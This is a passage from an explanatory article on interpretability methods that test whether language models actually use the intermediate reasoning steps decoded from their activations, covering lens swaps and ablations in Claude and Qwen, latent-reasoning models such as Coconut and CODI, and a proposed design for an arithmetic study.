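| Remainder of the probe direction | 28% |
| Remainder, with the lens part held fixed | 6% |

The last row uses a control called clamping. After swapping the remainder, the researchers held the lens part at its values from the unedited run, so later layers could not write the new step into it. The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that the remainder affects the answer mostly by changing the lens part in later layers.

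Clamping blocks a route, but it also keeps the original step in place, so the model may receive "China" from the clamped part and "France" from the edited one. This conflict could cause some of the drop. If the clamped words for China included "Beijing", the clamp would also hold back the new answer directly. The difference between 61% and 28% is more reliable because it doesn't depend on clamping.

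### Nanda's replication on Qwen

When Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia built their Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, they tested swapping decoded steps as well as reading them. They fitted the lens on 25 passages instead of 1,000, and had to write new questions suited to a weaker model. They measured how much each swap raised the probability of the new correct answer. They also swapped the answer itself, to check whether the step had any effect of its own.

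Swapping decoded steps worked on questions in other languages, and it had a weak effect in the right direction when the model had to name something it had silently chosen. On two-hop questions, swapping the answer worked better throughout than swapping the step, which had seemed at first to work weakly.

This undermines the two-hop result because swapping the step might only be a weaker way of swapping the answer. If the "France" vector overlaps with the "Paris" vector, replacing France with another country also removes part of the "Paris" vector. Replacing Paris removes all of it, so swapping the answer should work better at every depth, as it did in Qwen. Nanda attributes the Qwen result to the questions the model could answer, which were too easy and included pairs such as France and Paris whose representations are probably related in this way.

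Qwen may still use the step despite this result. Swapping the answer in late layers should work however the model computed it, because the swap changes what the model is about to output. Swapping the step can work only before the model has used it. A better test would compare the two swaps layer by layer on questions where the step and answer are unlikely to share directions, such as questions that ask for the first letter of a number.

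Swaps failed on poetry and on arithmetic, where the readings had also failed. Nanda suspects that the arithmetic failure came from an experimental error or a weaker model. Qwen's vocabulary might also have contributed, since Qwen models have usually split numbers into single digits, which would leave the lens with no vector for 21 to exchange for 30. Nanda is still convinced that models store intermediate values in a form that the Jacobian lens can partly access, largely because of the interventions in Claude. His Qwen results are therefore better evidence for the general method than for arithmetic or two-hop reasoning in particular.

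Later studies have found effective swaps in other models. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) used pairs of sentences, each missing a word, that involved the same relation but needed different concepts. The researchers replaced one sentence's concept with the other's and left the text unchanged. In five models, this made the other sentence's answer more likely in 27.6% to 60.9% of trials. In every model, full replacement worked better than only adding the new concept or only deleting the old one. The failed replication on GPT-2 tested only what the lens could read, so it isn't evidence against swaps.

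### Concepts that are present but not used

The Spanish passages described at the start are the clearest example of a readable concept that the model doesn't use for every task. Across eight passages, the lens showed the language about equally often in all four kinds of task, but swapping it changed the answers in only two of those kinds.

The swap changed the answer on essentially every trial when Claude had to name the language or use it to work out something else. For example, Claude gave the word for "hello" as "Bonjour" instead of "Hola", and the currency before the euro as the franc instead of the peseta. The swap had almost no effect when Claude had to continue the passage or notice a change of language. Claude still reported the change when the Spanish text contained a French sentence, even after the researchers had replaced "Spanish" with "French".

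When a swap doesn't change the output, it is usually unclear whether the edit was too weak. Here the successful tasks act as a positive control, because the same kind of edit on the same passages changed the answers that depended on the swapped information. But the researchers made the swap at the question's tokens, so a copy of the original information elsewhere may have guided the continuation.

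A second experiment concerned the length of a line of text. Language models keep track of how many characters they have written in a line so that they can break it in the right place. Gurnee and colleagues used passages with regular line breaks and replaced every count in the forties with the matching count in the sixties. For one passage, the results were:

| Task | Numbers in the lens | Original answer | After the swap |
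|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Line break in about the right place | No change |
| State the number of characters | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The other ten passages gave similar results. The model must have some information about the line's length to break it correctly, yet the lens showed no number. So a blank readout doesn't mean a model lacks the information.

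The change from F to S is good evidence that the model used the decoded step. The edit involved only numbers, but the answer was a letter, so the model must have worked out the first letter of the new number. The change from 46 to 65 fits slightly less well, since the matching count was 66. The lens often shows several neighbouring numbers when Claude counts characters, and the swap moved all of those in the forties, so the model may have answered with a neighbour of 66.

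### Removing many concepts at once

Swaps test particular steps. To measure how much models depend on these representations overall, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at every token position, across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, because removing those could have stopped the model from outputting the answer even if its reasoning was intact.

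Sonnet 4.5 normally gets nearly all of the two-hop questions right, but its accuracy fell almost to zero with the widest range of layers ablated. The ablation changed the model's predictions on ordinary text much less, so it hadn't simply broken the model. Across 14 tasks, the ablated model could still judge the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage, but it did worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 on tasks such as translation, summarising and completing analogies.

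The researchers also tested Claude on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with and without written reasoning. The ablation hurt Claude's performance much less when it could write out its steps. They think this is because Claude can write down intermediate results instead of holding them in its activations. That fits Kudo and colleagues' finding that the final answer depended mainly on activations in the written reasoning. But it may also be that any disturbance does more harm when a model solves a problem without writing anything. Applying random edits of the same size with and without written reasoning would help to separate these explanations.

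Removing ten vectors at every position can't show which of them mattered. For the sum that gives 49, the ablation might remove the vector for 21 along with those for "arithmetic", "doubled" and "multiply". It therefore supports the claim that silent reasoning depends on this kind of representation more strongly than the claim that any decoded step was necessary.

Whether a concept is necessary can also depend on the layer and the task. In another experiment, Claude read a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then had to name either the country described or a different one. Removing "France" from the early layers of the range where the lens works had little effect when the answer was France, but it made Claude name France about five times as often when it was supposed to name another country. Removing "France" from later layers made Claude less likely to say it in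 either task. The researchers concluded that the earlier representation helps the model avoid the word, while the later one helps it say the word. Someone who tested only the early layers, and only asked Claude to name the country described, would have concluded that the representation had no use.

### When an edit fails although the model uses the step

An edit can fail because it is made at too early or too late a layer. The *MicroLens* experiments on a small Gemma model included prompts for the opposite of a word. For "undue", the model answered "due". Replacing "undue" with "rural" changed the answer to "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. At layer 12, the lens could not yet decode either word, and from layer 21 onwards the information needed for the answer had already moved to later tokens. For another pair, "comfortable" and "unfold", the lens could decode "comfortable" only after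 the information had moved, so the edit failed at every layer. Researchers should therefore try a range of layers before they conclude that a model doesn't use a step.

The vector may also be wrong or incomplete. Claude has no single token for Tchaikovsky, and swapping the vectors for the first tokens of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" had no effect when it was asked the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer. Gurnee and colleagues then built a vector for each full name from passages that led up to it, and swapping those vectors changed the answer from Russian to German. Nanda expects imprecise vectors to cause more problems for interventions than for readings, because an ablation may remove only part of the concept, and a stronger edit also amplifies the error in the vector.

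Models can also restore what an edit removes. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, studied Ouro, a model that sends its activations through the same 48 layers four times. Each loop tended to rebuild the original content, so an edit had to continue through all the remaining loops to work. One of their ablations seemed to have no effect until they removed ten directions instead of one.

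Even a model without loops can have backup components that compensate when a part it relies on is disabled. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found several attention heads (components that copy information between tokens) that supplied the name "Mary". When they disabled these heads, others that had contributed little before made up for much of the loss. A small drop in performance after disabling a component is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't rely on it.

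One remedy is to disable the backup too, if researchers can find it. Another is to change the step's value instead of removing it, and to measure the probability of the new answer, not just check the model's top answer. Suppose one route reaches 49 by first adding the numbers to get 21, and a backup reaches 49 by doubling the numbers separately. If researchers change the 21 to 30, the first route leads to 67 while the backup still leads to 49. The model may continue to print 49, but the probability of 67 should rise.

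### When an edit works although the model doesn't use the step

A successful edit can mislead too, because it may put the model in a state that it never reaches on its own. In the example with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", a double-strength swap removes 8 units of "spider" and adds 8 of "ant", leaving −3 units of "spider" and 9 of "ant". Real prompts may never produce such values. If they don't, the model's response to the edit is weak evidence of how it normally works.

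Researchers can reduce this risk by patching in values recorded from real prompts and by using the weakest edit that works. They can also compare the result with a random edit of the same size, as the study of five models did. This control is fairly easy to pass, since most random directions have little to do with anything the model represents. A harder control is to swap two concepts that should not matter. If replacing "horse" with "ant" also makes Claude say that the animal that spins webs has six legs, then adding "ant" is enough to produce the 6, and the original result doesn't show that Claude was using "spider".

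The edit may also act through a pathway that is normally dormant. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). In a simple version, an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for a spider and −1 for an ant, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 on ordinary prompts, but would make the model answer "6" if it became −1. A spider is then (1, 0) and an ant is (−1, 0), and neither affects the answer.

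Now suppose a researcher patches only along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The spider activation has a component of 1/√2 along this direction and the ant activation has −1/√2. Replacing one with the other subtracts √2 × v, which is (1, 1):

(1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1)

The second number is now −1, so the model answers "6". The edit uses a real difference between spiders and ants to activate a pathway that is normally inactive for both.

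Patching the whole activation reveals the problem because it replaces (1, 0) with (−1, 0), which leaves the second number at 0 and the answer unchanged. If a narrower patch changes the answer when patching the whole activation doesn't, the narrower patch may have activated a dormant pathway. Researchers can also remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore and repeat the patch. In this example, that leaves only the second number, which is 0 for both animals, so the patch has no effect.

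In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations of a network can meet it. For instance, a model may spread one concept over several neurons, and a direction that describes the concept well may include some neurons that later layers ignore. They also attributed the illusions found in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their edits. Their argument is a good reason not to reject a result just because part of the direction has no effect, but researchers still need to explain why a narrow edit works when a full patch fails.

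The swap formula gives some protection against dormant pathways. The size of the edit depends on the difference between the two amounts in c, so the swap changes almost nothing if the activation contains almost no "spider" or "ant". An arbitrary vector added at a fixed strength has no such limit. But the amount of "spider" that the formula measures could still come from a part of the activation that later layers ignore, so agreement with an edit built in another way is valuable. Nanda considers the earlier check on 21, 42 and 49 significant support of this kind because its edits did not use the lens.

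## Models trained to reason in hidden vectors: Coconut and CODI

Ordinary language models learn to reason silently as a side effect of training, but researchers have also built models specifically for it. Coconut (Hao et al., 2024) and CODI (Shen et al., 2025) produce a fixed number of hidden vectors before they write an answer. Some versions are small enough for academic researchers to train, which lets them choose problems with known steps. They can also train a second model that differs from the first in only one way, which nobody outside Anthropic can do with Claude.

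### How a vector takes the place of a written step

When an ordinary model writes "21", it converts its last-layer vector into a token, and the next position starts from that token's own fixed vector. Coconut and CODI skip the token and feed the last-layer vector back in:

input at the next position = g(last-layer vector at this position)

In Coconut, g leaves the vector unchanged, while CODI can pass it through a small learned layer. Each latent vector goes through every layer again, so six of them make the longest possible chain of steps about seven times as long as in a single pass, whereas filler tokens don't lengthen it.

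Both methods start from problems with written solutions. Coconut removes the written steps in stages. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the model would first learn to write all three steps and the answer. In the next stage, one or more latent vectors replace "4 + 17 = 21", and the model still writes the rest. Vectors then replace the second step and then the third, until only the vectors and the answer remain. Training scores only the text the model writes, not the vectors.

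CODI trains in a single stage, with one network in two roles. As the teacher, the network writes out the whole solution. As the student, it produces latent vectors and then writes only the answer. Training reduces the sum of three quantities:

total loss = teacher's errors in the solution + student's errors in the answer + difference between their hidden states just before the answer

The last term, called self-distillation, pushes the student's hidden state towards the one the teacher reaches after writing out the steps. It applies just before the answer, so no latent vector has to match a particular step.

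This kind of training makes step-like readouts likely. In Coconut's second stage, the model has to continue with "21 × 2 = 42" right after the latent vectors, so it helps if they contain 21, perhaps in the same form that used to make the model write "21". CODI also trains the weights that produce the vectors to write the steps. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) tested which part of CODI's training matters, using problems with 31 operations. The last intermediate value was still readable from the latent vectors when they removed the distillation term, but not when they also removed the teacher's training.

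But the finished model doesn't have to use these vectors. In Coconut's last stage, training scores only the answer, and the model can still attend to every token of the question. It could work out 49 directly from the question, and the 21 in its vectors would then just be left over from an earlier stage.

### Following one value through six vectors

Liang and Pan trained CODI on problems in which each result feeds into the next. The model multiplies the current value by the next number, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50:

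s_t = s_(t−1) × x_t + 1 (mod 50)

For the numbers 4, 7 and 12, the first operation gives 4 × 7 + 1 = 29. The second gives 29 × 12 + 1 = 349, which leaves a remainder of 49. The model was tiny, with three layers, two attention heads per layer and six latent vectors.

On problems with two operations, the logit lens gave the correct intermediate value (29 in the example) an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71 at each of the six vectors. Linear probes decoded it at all six with close to 100% accuracy. The last number in the problem, 12, was largely unreadable in these vectors, but a probe could read it at the position just before the answer. This suggests that the vectors hold the 29 and the model combines it with the 12 at the end. The vectors are therefore unlikely to contain the answer already, since it depends on the 12.

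To test this, Liang and Pan changed the second number so that the model gave a wrong answer, then restored the original activation at one position. Restoring it at the marker just before the first latent vector corrected every answer. Restoring it at the first vector corrected about 80% of answers, and restoring it at the second corrected about 70% in the earlier layers. Restoring it at later vectors corrected none.

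They also swapped in activations from another problem that had the same last number but a different intermediate value. In a separate test, they let the answer position read only one of these positions at a time.

| Position | Answer changed to the other problem's | Accuracy when the model could read only this position |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Vector 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Vector 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
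| Vector 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Vector 6 | 0% | 28% |
| End marker | 0% | 4% |

The value was readable at vector 6, but swapping that vector never changed the answer to match. The swap may have failed because the old value remained in the first five vectors, where the model could still use it, just as changing one component in an ordinary model can fail when a backup remains. A swap at vector 1 also changes the five vectors after it, because each vector is the input to the next. The later copies are therefore not necessarily by-products, and the last column shows that some are usable. The model got 94% right with only vector 3 to read, and 80% with only vector 4.

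The top row is more surprising because the swap works best at the start marker, before the model has fed back any vectors. Probes could also decode the intermediate value there after the second layer. The model therefore probably computed the 29 in an ordinary forward pass and only stored it in the latent vectors until using it at the answer position.

These swaps replaced whole activations, which might contain 4 and 7 as well as 29. A narrower edit, like the lens swaps in Claude, would therefore be stronger evidence that the model uses the 29.

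### Longer problems and partial sequences

A calculation with three operations has two intermediate values. In most runs, the first was readable early in the latent vectors and the second around the marker that ends them, which is the order the calculation requires. But the result depended on the random seed and model size, and in some runs only the second value was clearly readable in the vectors.

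With four or more operations, the model usually showed only the last intermediate value, or sometimes the last two. On five-operation problems, for example, the third of the four intermediate values appeared in the early vectors and the fourth towards the end. Liang and Pan tried up to 20 latent vectors and up to seven layers on the 31-operation problems, but neither change reliably produced a fuller sequence of intermediate values.

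They explain this by how much each operation forgets. If the next number is 10, multiplying by it and dividing by 50 can leave only 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40. Ten different values then lead to each result, and much of the earlier calculation stops mattering. With a divisor of 50, 29 of the 49 possible multipliers merge values in this way. The chance that the last three multipliers all preserve everything is

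(20/49)³ ≈ 0.07,

or about 7%. With a prime divisor such as 41, no multiplier merges values, so every earlier number continues to matter. The last intermediate value then stopped being readable in the vectors. Accuracy over problems of all lengths up to 31 operations was 44% with a divisor of 50, but only 9% with 41. A model trained to write out its steps got 100% with both.

Liang and Pan found the same pattern in a task with random lookup tables in place of arithmetic, so it isn't specific to prime numbers. The explanation is plausible, and it complicates the search for missing steps. If the next multiplier is 10, the model needs only the current value's remainder after division by 5. It could keep only that remainder, in which case a decoder looking for the exact value might find nothing.

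### The same readouts without the feedback

The patterns researchers find in latent vectors may not come from feeding vectors back into the model. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained Coconut and CODI from GPT-2, alongside models that each lacked one component. Their "pause" model followed Coconut's staged curriculum but received the same learned inputs at the latent positions for every problem. Another model kept Coconut's feedback but took 30% of its training steps from the wrong stage of the curriculum.

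One of Aswal and colleagues' tasks was ProsQA, in which the model follows logical links from one category to another. Earlier researchers had described Coconut's reasoning as a search because its vectors seem to favour several possible paths at first and then narrow down to the right one. In Aswal and colleagues' tests, a correct option ranked first among the candidates 64% of the time before any latent vectors and 93% of the time after four. The figure rose from 65% to 97% in the pause model, so feedback isn't needed to produce the pattern. Removing all the vectors lowered Coconut's accuracy only from 98.0% to 97.8%, so it didn't need them to solve the problems.

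The pause model can still compute at these positions, as other models do at filler tokens, so its narrowing pattern could reflect some computation on the problem. But the pattern can't be evidence of a search that depends on feeding vectors back.

For the second task, the GSM8K maths problems, the researchers applied the model's output layer to the last-layer vectors and counted how often a position showed a value from the written solution.

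| Model, based on GPT-2 | Positions showing a value from the solution | Accuracy | Accuracy without the latent positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 41.5% | 41.8% | about 25% |
| Coconut | 45.4% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 42.1% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Pause model | 62.1% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

The model with the most readable steps was the least accurate. A model trained only to write out its solutions, without latent positions, still showed a value from the solution 28.2% of the time when the researchers gave it latent positions. The rate for GPT-2 with no training on the task was 0.4%. Training on written solutions is therefore probably enough to produce many of these readouts.

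The values also often failed to match the corresponding written step. In CODI, the first reading matched the first step 64% of the time, but the third matched the third step only 15% of the time and the fifth matched the fifth only 3%. This is weak evidence that the model uses the vectors to work through the written solution in order.

Removing the latent positions made both Coconut and CODI much less accurate on arithmetic. Some of that drop may come from the unfamiliar format, because by the end of training these models had learned to answer after latent vectors. The mixed-stage model did better without them, perhaps because it had kept practising written solutions and went back to writing out its steps.

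A patching test gives better evidence. Aswal and colleagues ran each model on a problem with a different answer and then restored activations from the original problem. They measured the effect as

recovery = 1 − (distance from the original output after restoring / distance before restoring)

A recovery of 1 means the original output returned completely. On arithmetic, restoring all the latent positions together recovered more of Coconut's and CODI's original output than restoring any other positions did. Restoring one vector at a time had a small effect. On ProsQA, restoring the vectors had no effect.

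When the researchers repeated the arithmetic test on Llama 3.2 1B, the recovery remained large only in CODI. It was negligible in Coconut, although removing the vectors still lowered Coconut's accuracy from 33.2% to 12.1%. CODI's vectors therefore carry information that matters for arithmetic in both base models, but that information could be the numbers in the question, an intermediate value or the answer itself.

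Aswal and colleagues also looked for the directions in each vector that most affected the model's loss. Removing these directions lowered accuracy on arithmetic, while removing the same number of random directions did not. On ProsQA, removing them had little effect, but greatly amplifying them changed some answers. They concluded that models use latent vectors to varying degrees, so classifying the vectors as either "used" or "bypassed" is too crude. The removal results support this better than the amplification results, because amplifying directions to as much as 100 times their normal strength is unnatural.

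### Which vectors matter, and when the model settles on an answer

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, Llama 3 1B and Qwen3-4B by setting one latent vector at a time to zero and letting the model recompute everything after it. On GSM8K, this changed around 10–20% of answers or more in several of the models. On CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. The middle vectors mattered most in several cases. Coconut was generally more sensitive than CODI, and stronger base models were less sensitive than weaker ones.

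Setting a vector to zero can also create an unnatural state, so Li and colleagues tried five other edits on CODI, such as replacing the vector with an average one. The same vectors still tended to matter most, so the uneven pattern is less likely to come from using zeros. These tests don't show what the important vectors contain.

They also made the models answer after fewer than six vectors. On CommonsenseQA, the first few vectors were enough for most of the questions a model could solve. On GSM8K, the number of questions solved often kept rising up to the sixth vector. However, a question counted as solved from the first correct answer onwards, even if the model would have got it wrong one vector later. This number could therefore never fall, and a model that just changed its guess from vector to vector would also seem to improve.

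To see how influence spread, Li and colleagues changed one vector and measured how much this altered the probabilities of the answer's tokens at each later vector. In models that wrote out their reasoning, each step mostly influenced the next one. In latent models, the strongest influence often skipped ahead, and in Coconut it often went straight from an early vector to the last. These models could still be calculating step by step, because a later position can sometimes read a value directly from a much earlier one. In Liang and Pan's model, for example, the answer position could read the intermediate value directly from any of the first four vectors.

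Another experiment asked when a model settles on an answer. Li and colleagues took yes-or-no questions that a model answered differently from one run to the next, and calculated a score at each latent vector:

score = the smaller of P(yes) and P(no)

A score of 0.5 means both answers have equal support, and a score near 0 means one has almost all of it. When the researchers took the probabilities from the model's output, the score was low from the first vector onwards. When they took them from a probe, the score was much higher until it dropped at the last vector. They concluded that one answer dominates the output early, while both remain available in the internal representation for longer.

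The probe scores may be high simply because the probe can't detect which answer the model favours. Such a probe would give each answer about 50%, which produces the highest possible score. To show that the other answer was still available, researchers could strengthen it at a middle vector and check whether the model switched to it. Li and colleagues did not test this, so the gap is a difference between two readouts and not yet a causal finding.

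### Edits that do more than removal

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for latent vectors, describing them as faithful, compressed versions of written steps. They averaged small groups of vectors and trained a linear map to turn each average into the model's hidden state at the end of the matching written step. The map's output was much closer to that state than the unmapped vectors were. This comparison is weak because hidden states from different problems are often similar, so a map that always produced the average written-step state might also come closer than the unmapped vectors.

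Chang and colleagues' interventions are more informative. Removing all the latent vectors changed 10.7% of answers, and keeping only the first changed 8.7%. They describe the early vectors as "causal hubs", but keeping the first one prevented only about a fifth of the changes. Turning an early vector towards a state that supports the answer changed 21.5% of answers, and nudging it in the direction that made the correct answer more likely changed 24.1%. Each edit changed at least twice as many answers as removing every vector, so the edits probably added information that the vectors don't normally supply. They are therefore better evidence that a model can be steered through its latent vectors than that it normally relies on them.

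The researchers also moved the whole sequence of vectors from one problem to another. If the vectors held a complete solution, the model should usually have switched to the other problem's answer. Its answer changed in only 2.5% of cases, compared with 95.0% when they moved a written solution. They stress that moving the vectors favoured the other problem's answer more consistently than moving written solutions did (48.3% against 30.0%), but moving the vectors changed so few answers that this is poor evidence that they transfer a plan.

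Similar edits raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, without retraining. The gains appeared in every comparison, so they are probably not all noise. But an edit can improve answers even if the model used none of the decoded steps.

### Where the four studies disagree

| Study | Task | Decoder | Intervention | Behavioural test | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
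| Liang and Pan | Chains of multiplication and addition with remainders; lookup tables | Logit lens, linear probes | Restoring and swapping activations, blocking attention | Whether the answer recovers or follows the swap | CODI computes short chains step by step, but shows only the last steps of long ones |
| Li and colleagues | GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, yes-or-no questions | Early answers, output probabilities, probes | Changing one vector | Changed answers, accuracy after fewer vectors | Vectors have different roles, and influence often skips ahead |
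| Aswal and colleagues | ProsQA, GSM8K | Output layer applied to latent positions | Removing vectors, restoring activations, scaling directions | Accuracy, recovery of the original output | Readable patterns don't establish a mechanism, and use varies by task |
| Chang and colleagues | GSM8K, harder and reworded maths problems, yes-or-no questions | Linear map to written steps, output layer | Removing, steering and transplanting vectors | Changed answers, accuracy after edits | Vectors are faithful versions of written steps, and early ones matter most |

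Only Liang and Pan moved a known intermediate value from one problem to another and checked whether the model gave the matching answer. A three-layer CODI model did so on two-operation problems in 90.1% of cases when they moved the value at the start marker and in 80.1% at the first vector. The other three studies found that the vectors affect answers on GSM8K, but none changed a single decoded number and checked for the answer that should follow.

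Aswal and colleagues disagree with Chang and colleagues about whether a resemblance to written steps is evidence of reasoning. Aswal and colleagues have the better case because, unlike Chang and colleagues, they trained a control model without feedback, and they found even more readable values in it.

The studies' results also differ on which vectors matter most. Liang and Pan point to the early ones, as do Chang and colleagues, while Li and colleagues often found the largest effects in the middle. Changes to early vectors carry forward to later ones in all these experiments, so that alone can't explain the difference, which probably comes from the tasks and models used.

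Liang and Pan's results are compatible with those of Aswal and colleagues because the two studies tested different claims. A model can use an intermediate value even if it doesn't need feedback to compute it. Liang and Pan also trained a three-layer model on final answers alone, with no latent vectors or written steps, and could read each intermediate value at the next number in the problem. In a five-layer version, these values were hardly readable. Training on written steps therefore makes readable values more likely, but a model can sometimes develop them without such training.

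### From small models to large ones

Positive results from these models don't transfer reliably even to other small models. Changing the divisor from 50 to 41 removed the readable values in Liang and Pan's model, and moving from GPT-2 to Llama 3.2 1B removed most of the effect of restoring Coconut's vectors. A rate such as 90.1% is therefore very weak evidence of how often Claude or GPT-6 Astra uses a decoded step.

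These models are also poor guides to how much reasoning a large model can do without writing out its steps. On GSM8K, the Llama version of Coconut got 33.2% right, while the same base model trained to write its steps got 53.3%. Most of these latent-reasoning models learned a single task, and they have fixed positions for latent reasoning. A general model might hold an intermediate value at any token, and its developers may never have trained it to match a particular written solution. Astra's reported recurrent depth also differs from the method these models use, because it doesn't feed a finished vector into a new position.

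The negative results are more useful for large models. In the pause model, the steps are readable even though the feedback did not produce them, so being able to read the steps does not by itself show that the feedback produced them. Anyone who makes this inference about a large model needs a reason to think that it holds there.

Liang and Pan's start marker also suggests a control that doesn't require training a second model. In a model that repeats its layers, researchers can look for the intermediate value after the first loop. If the value is already there and changing it changes the answer, the model didn't need the later loops to compute it, although it may still need them to use it.

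## Combining the tests on one arithmetic problem

Gurnee and colleagues decoded and edited the steps of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. A complete study would add the test of natural errors and run all the tests on the same problems, so that each test could rule out explanations that the others can't. The design below is a proposal for such a study. Its numbers are invented unless they come from a named study.

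The study needs a claim that could be false. For problems of the form (*a* + *b*) × *c* + *d*, the claim could be that later layers take the value that the decoder reads as *a* + *b* and multiply it by *c*. The claim covers one model, and only the layer and token position where the decoder finds the value. If the model multiplied a different copy of the sum, the claim would be false, even if the model still solved the problem step by step.

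### Choosing the problems

The model should have a separate token for every number up to 999, as Llama 3 does, so that a lens can show "21" and the model can give its answer as one token. It should answer without writing any steps.

Drawing *a* and *b* at random would make middling sums far more common than small or large ones. To avoid this, researchers can draw the sum first (from 12 to 60), split it into two parts of at least 2, and draw *c* (2 to 9) and *d* (2 to 60) independently. This gives about 760,000 problems, with no answer above 600. The answer no longer determines the sum, since 187 could be 30 × 6 + 7, 45 × 4 + 7 or 60 × 3 + 7. Larger answers still tend to come from larger sums, so researchers should measure how well they can guess the sum from the answer alone, and credit a probe only for accuracy above that level.

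Next, they divide the pairs of numbers into three groups, keeping 4 + 17 and 17 + 4 in the same group. They use the first group to train decoders and build edits, and the second to choose the layer, position and strength of the edit. The third is the test set, which they don't look at until they have fixed everything else. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) did something similar in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They picked the best direction for changing a model's behaviour on one set of held-out data, and accepted it only if it beat the standard direction by at least 10% on another. An arithmetic study could also keep one multiplier, say 7, for the test set, to see whether an edit works with an operation that wasn't used to build it.

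The study also needs sums that the model has no reason to use. These two prompts differ by one letter:

P = 4 + 17, Q = 8 + 15; P × 2 + 7 =  
P = 4 + 17, Q = 8 + 15; Q × 2 + 7 =

The answers are 49 and 53. The activations are identical before the letter that differs, so a 21 that the decoder finds there can't depend on whether the problem requires it. After that letter, if the model uses the sum, the decoder should find 21 more often in the P version and 23 more often in the Q version.

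Finally, the test set must be large enough to contain enough natural errors. If the decoded sum is wrong on 2% of problems, 10,000 problems give 200 trials for checking whether a wrong sum leads to the matching wrong answer. A match rate near 50% would then have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. If there are too few errors, researchers can use problems with larger numbers, but they shouldn't add noise to the activations, because the resulting errors wouldn't be the model's own.

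Researchers must also decide in advance what counts as a wrong reading. When Gurnee and colleagues traced the sum through Claude Sonnet 4.5, they grouped readings of 26, 29 and "twent" with 21, because the lens can return a close but inexact reading while a value is still forming. A stricter rule would count the 26 as an error.

### What each explanation predicts

Before they read the test data, the researchers write down what they expect under each of the four explanations of a decoded 21:

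| Test | The model uses the sum | The sum is a by-product | The decoder infers it from the question or answer | The decoder creates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout against controls | Needed sum appears more often than unneeded sum | Both may appear equally often | Accuracy falls when the question or answer no longer gives the sum away | Sum also appears in an untrained model, or wherever the search is wide enough |
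| Layer order | Sum, then product, then answer | Often the same order | Sum appears when the operands or the answer become readable | Order changes with the decoder |
| Wrong sums | Matching wrong answers, well above the shuffled baseline | About the baseline | Always match if the decoder works back from the answer | About the baseline |
| Harder addition | More wrong answers, through wrong sums | More wrong sums, but no more wrong answers because of them | Depends on what the decoder reads | No link between wrong readings and answers |
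| Replacing 21 with 23 | 53 | 49 | 49, or 53 if the edit contains the answer | 49 |

Researchers can make only the addition harder by changing the numbers being added while keeping their sum the same. For example, 6 + 15 and 10 + 11 both make 21, but only 6 + 15 requires a carry. Carries may not be harder for a model, so researchers should first measure how often it gets each addition wrong on its own. If the model uses the sum, the harder addition should cause more wrong answers overall, but accuracy should not depend on which numbers were added in trials where the model has correctly reached 21. A model that doubles the numbers separately has to add 12 and 30, or 20 and 22, so its accuracy should depend on the difficulty of those additions instead.

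Each prediction also needs a threshold. Merin counted a value as used if editing it changed the answer at least 10 percentage points more often than a random edit did, with a confidence interval above zero. It counted as unused if the upper end of the interval was below 2 points. All other results were unclear. Merin drew no conclusion from a test that failed on a case where the answer was known. One of Merin's own tests failed this way because it missed a computed value that the model was about to write, so Merin replaced the test and tried the new version on fresh cases before applying it to open questions.

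Strict rules can leave many cases undecided. Sadeghi and Becker also compared how well directions for reading and changing concepts transfer between models, and their thresholds classified only three of twelve model pairs. Leaving cases undecided is still better than choosing a threshold after seeing which one gives a clear result.

### Changing the sum and the operation after it

To replace 21 with 23, researchers can use the average difference between activations on problems with those two sums. If the model uses the sum, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 should now give 53. But the edit might contain the answer as well as the sum, and the same edit on a problem with a different multiplier can reveal this:

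| What the edit changes | Answer to (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 | Answer to (4 + 17) × 3 + 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the model uses | 49 | 70 |
| The sum, from 21 to 23 | 53 | 76 |
| The answer, to a stored 53 | 53 | 53 |
| The answer, by adding 4 | 53 | 74 |

Changing the final addend from 7 to 9 would be less useful, because changing the sum and adding 4 to the answer would both give 55.

Gurnee and colleagues ran a version of this test in Sonnet 4.5. Replacing 21 with 63 changed the model's top answer to 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 changed it to 70, which is 63 + 7. The same new number led to different answers depending on which step it replaced, so the replacement can't have worked by inserting one fixed answer. They also replaced the concept "doubled" with "tripled", and the answer became 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. This is strong evidence that later layers operate on these values,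 but it comes from a single arithmetic problem.

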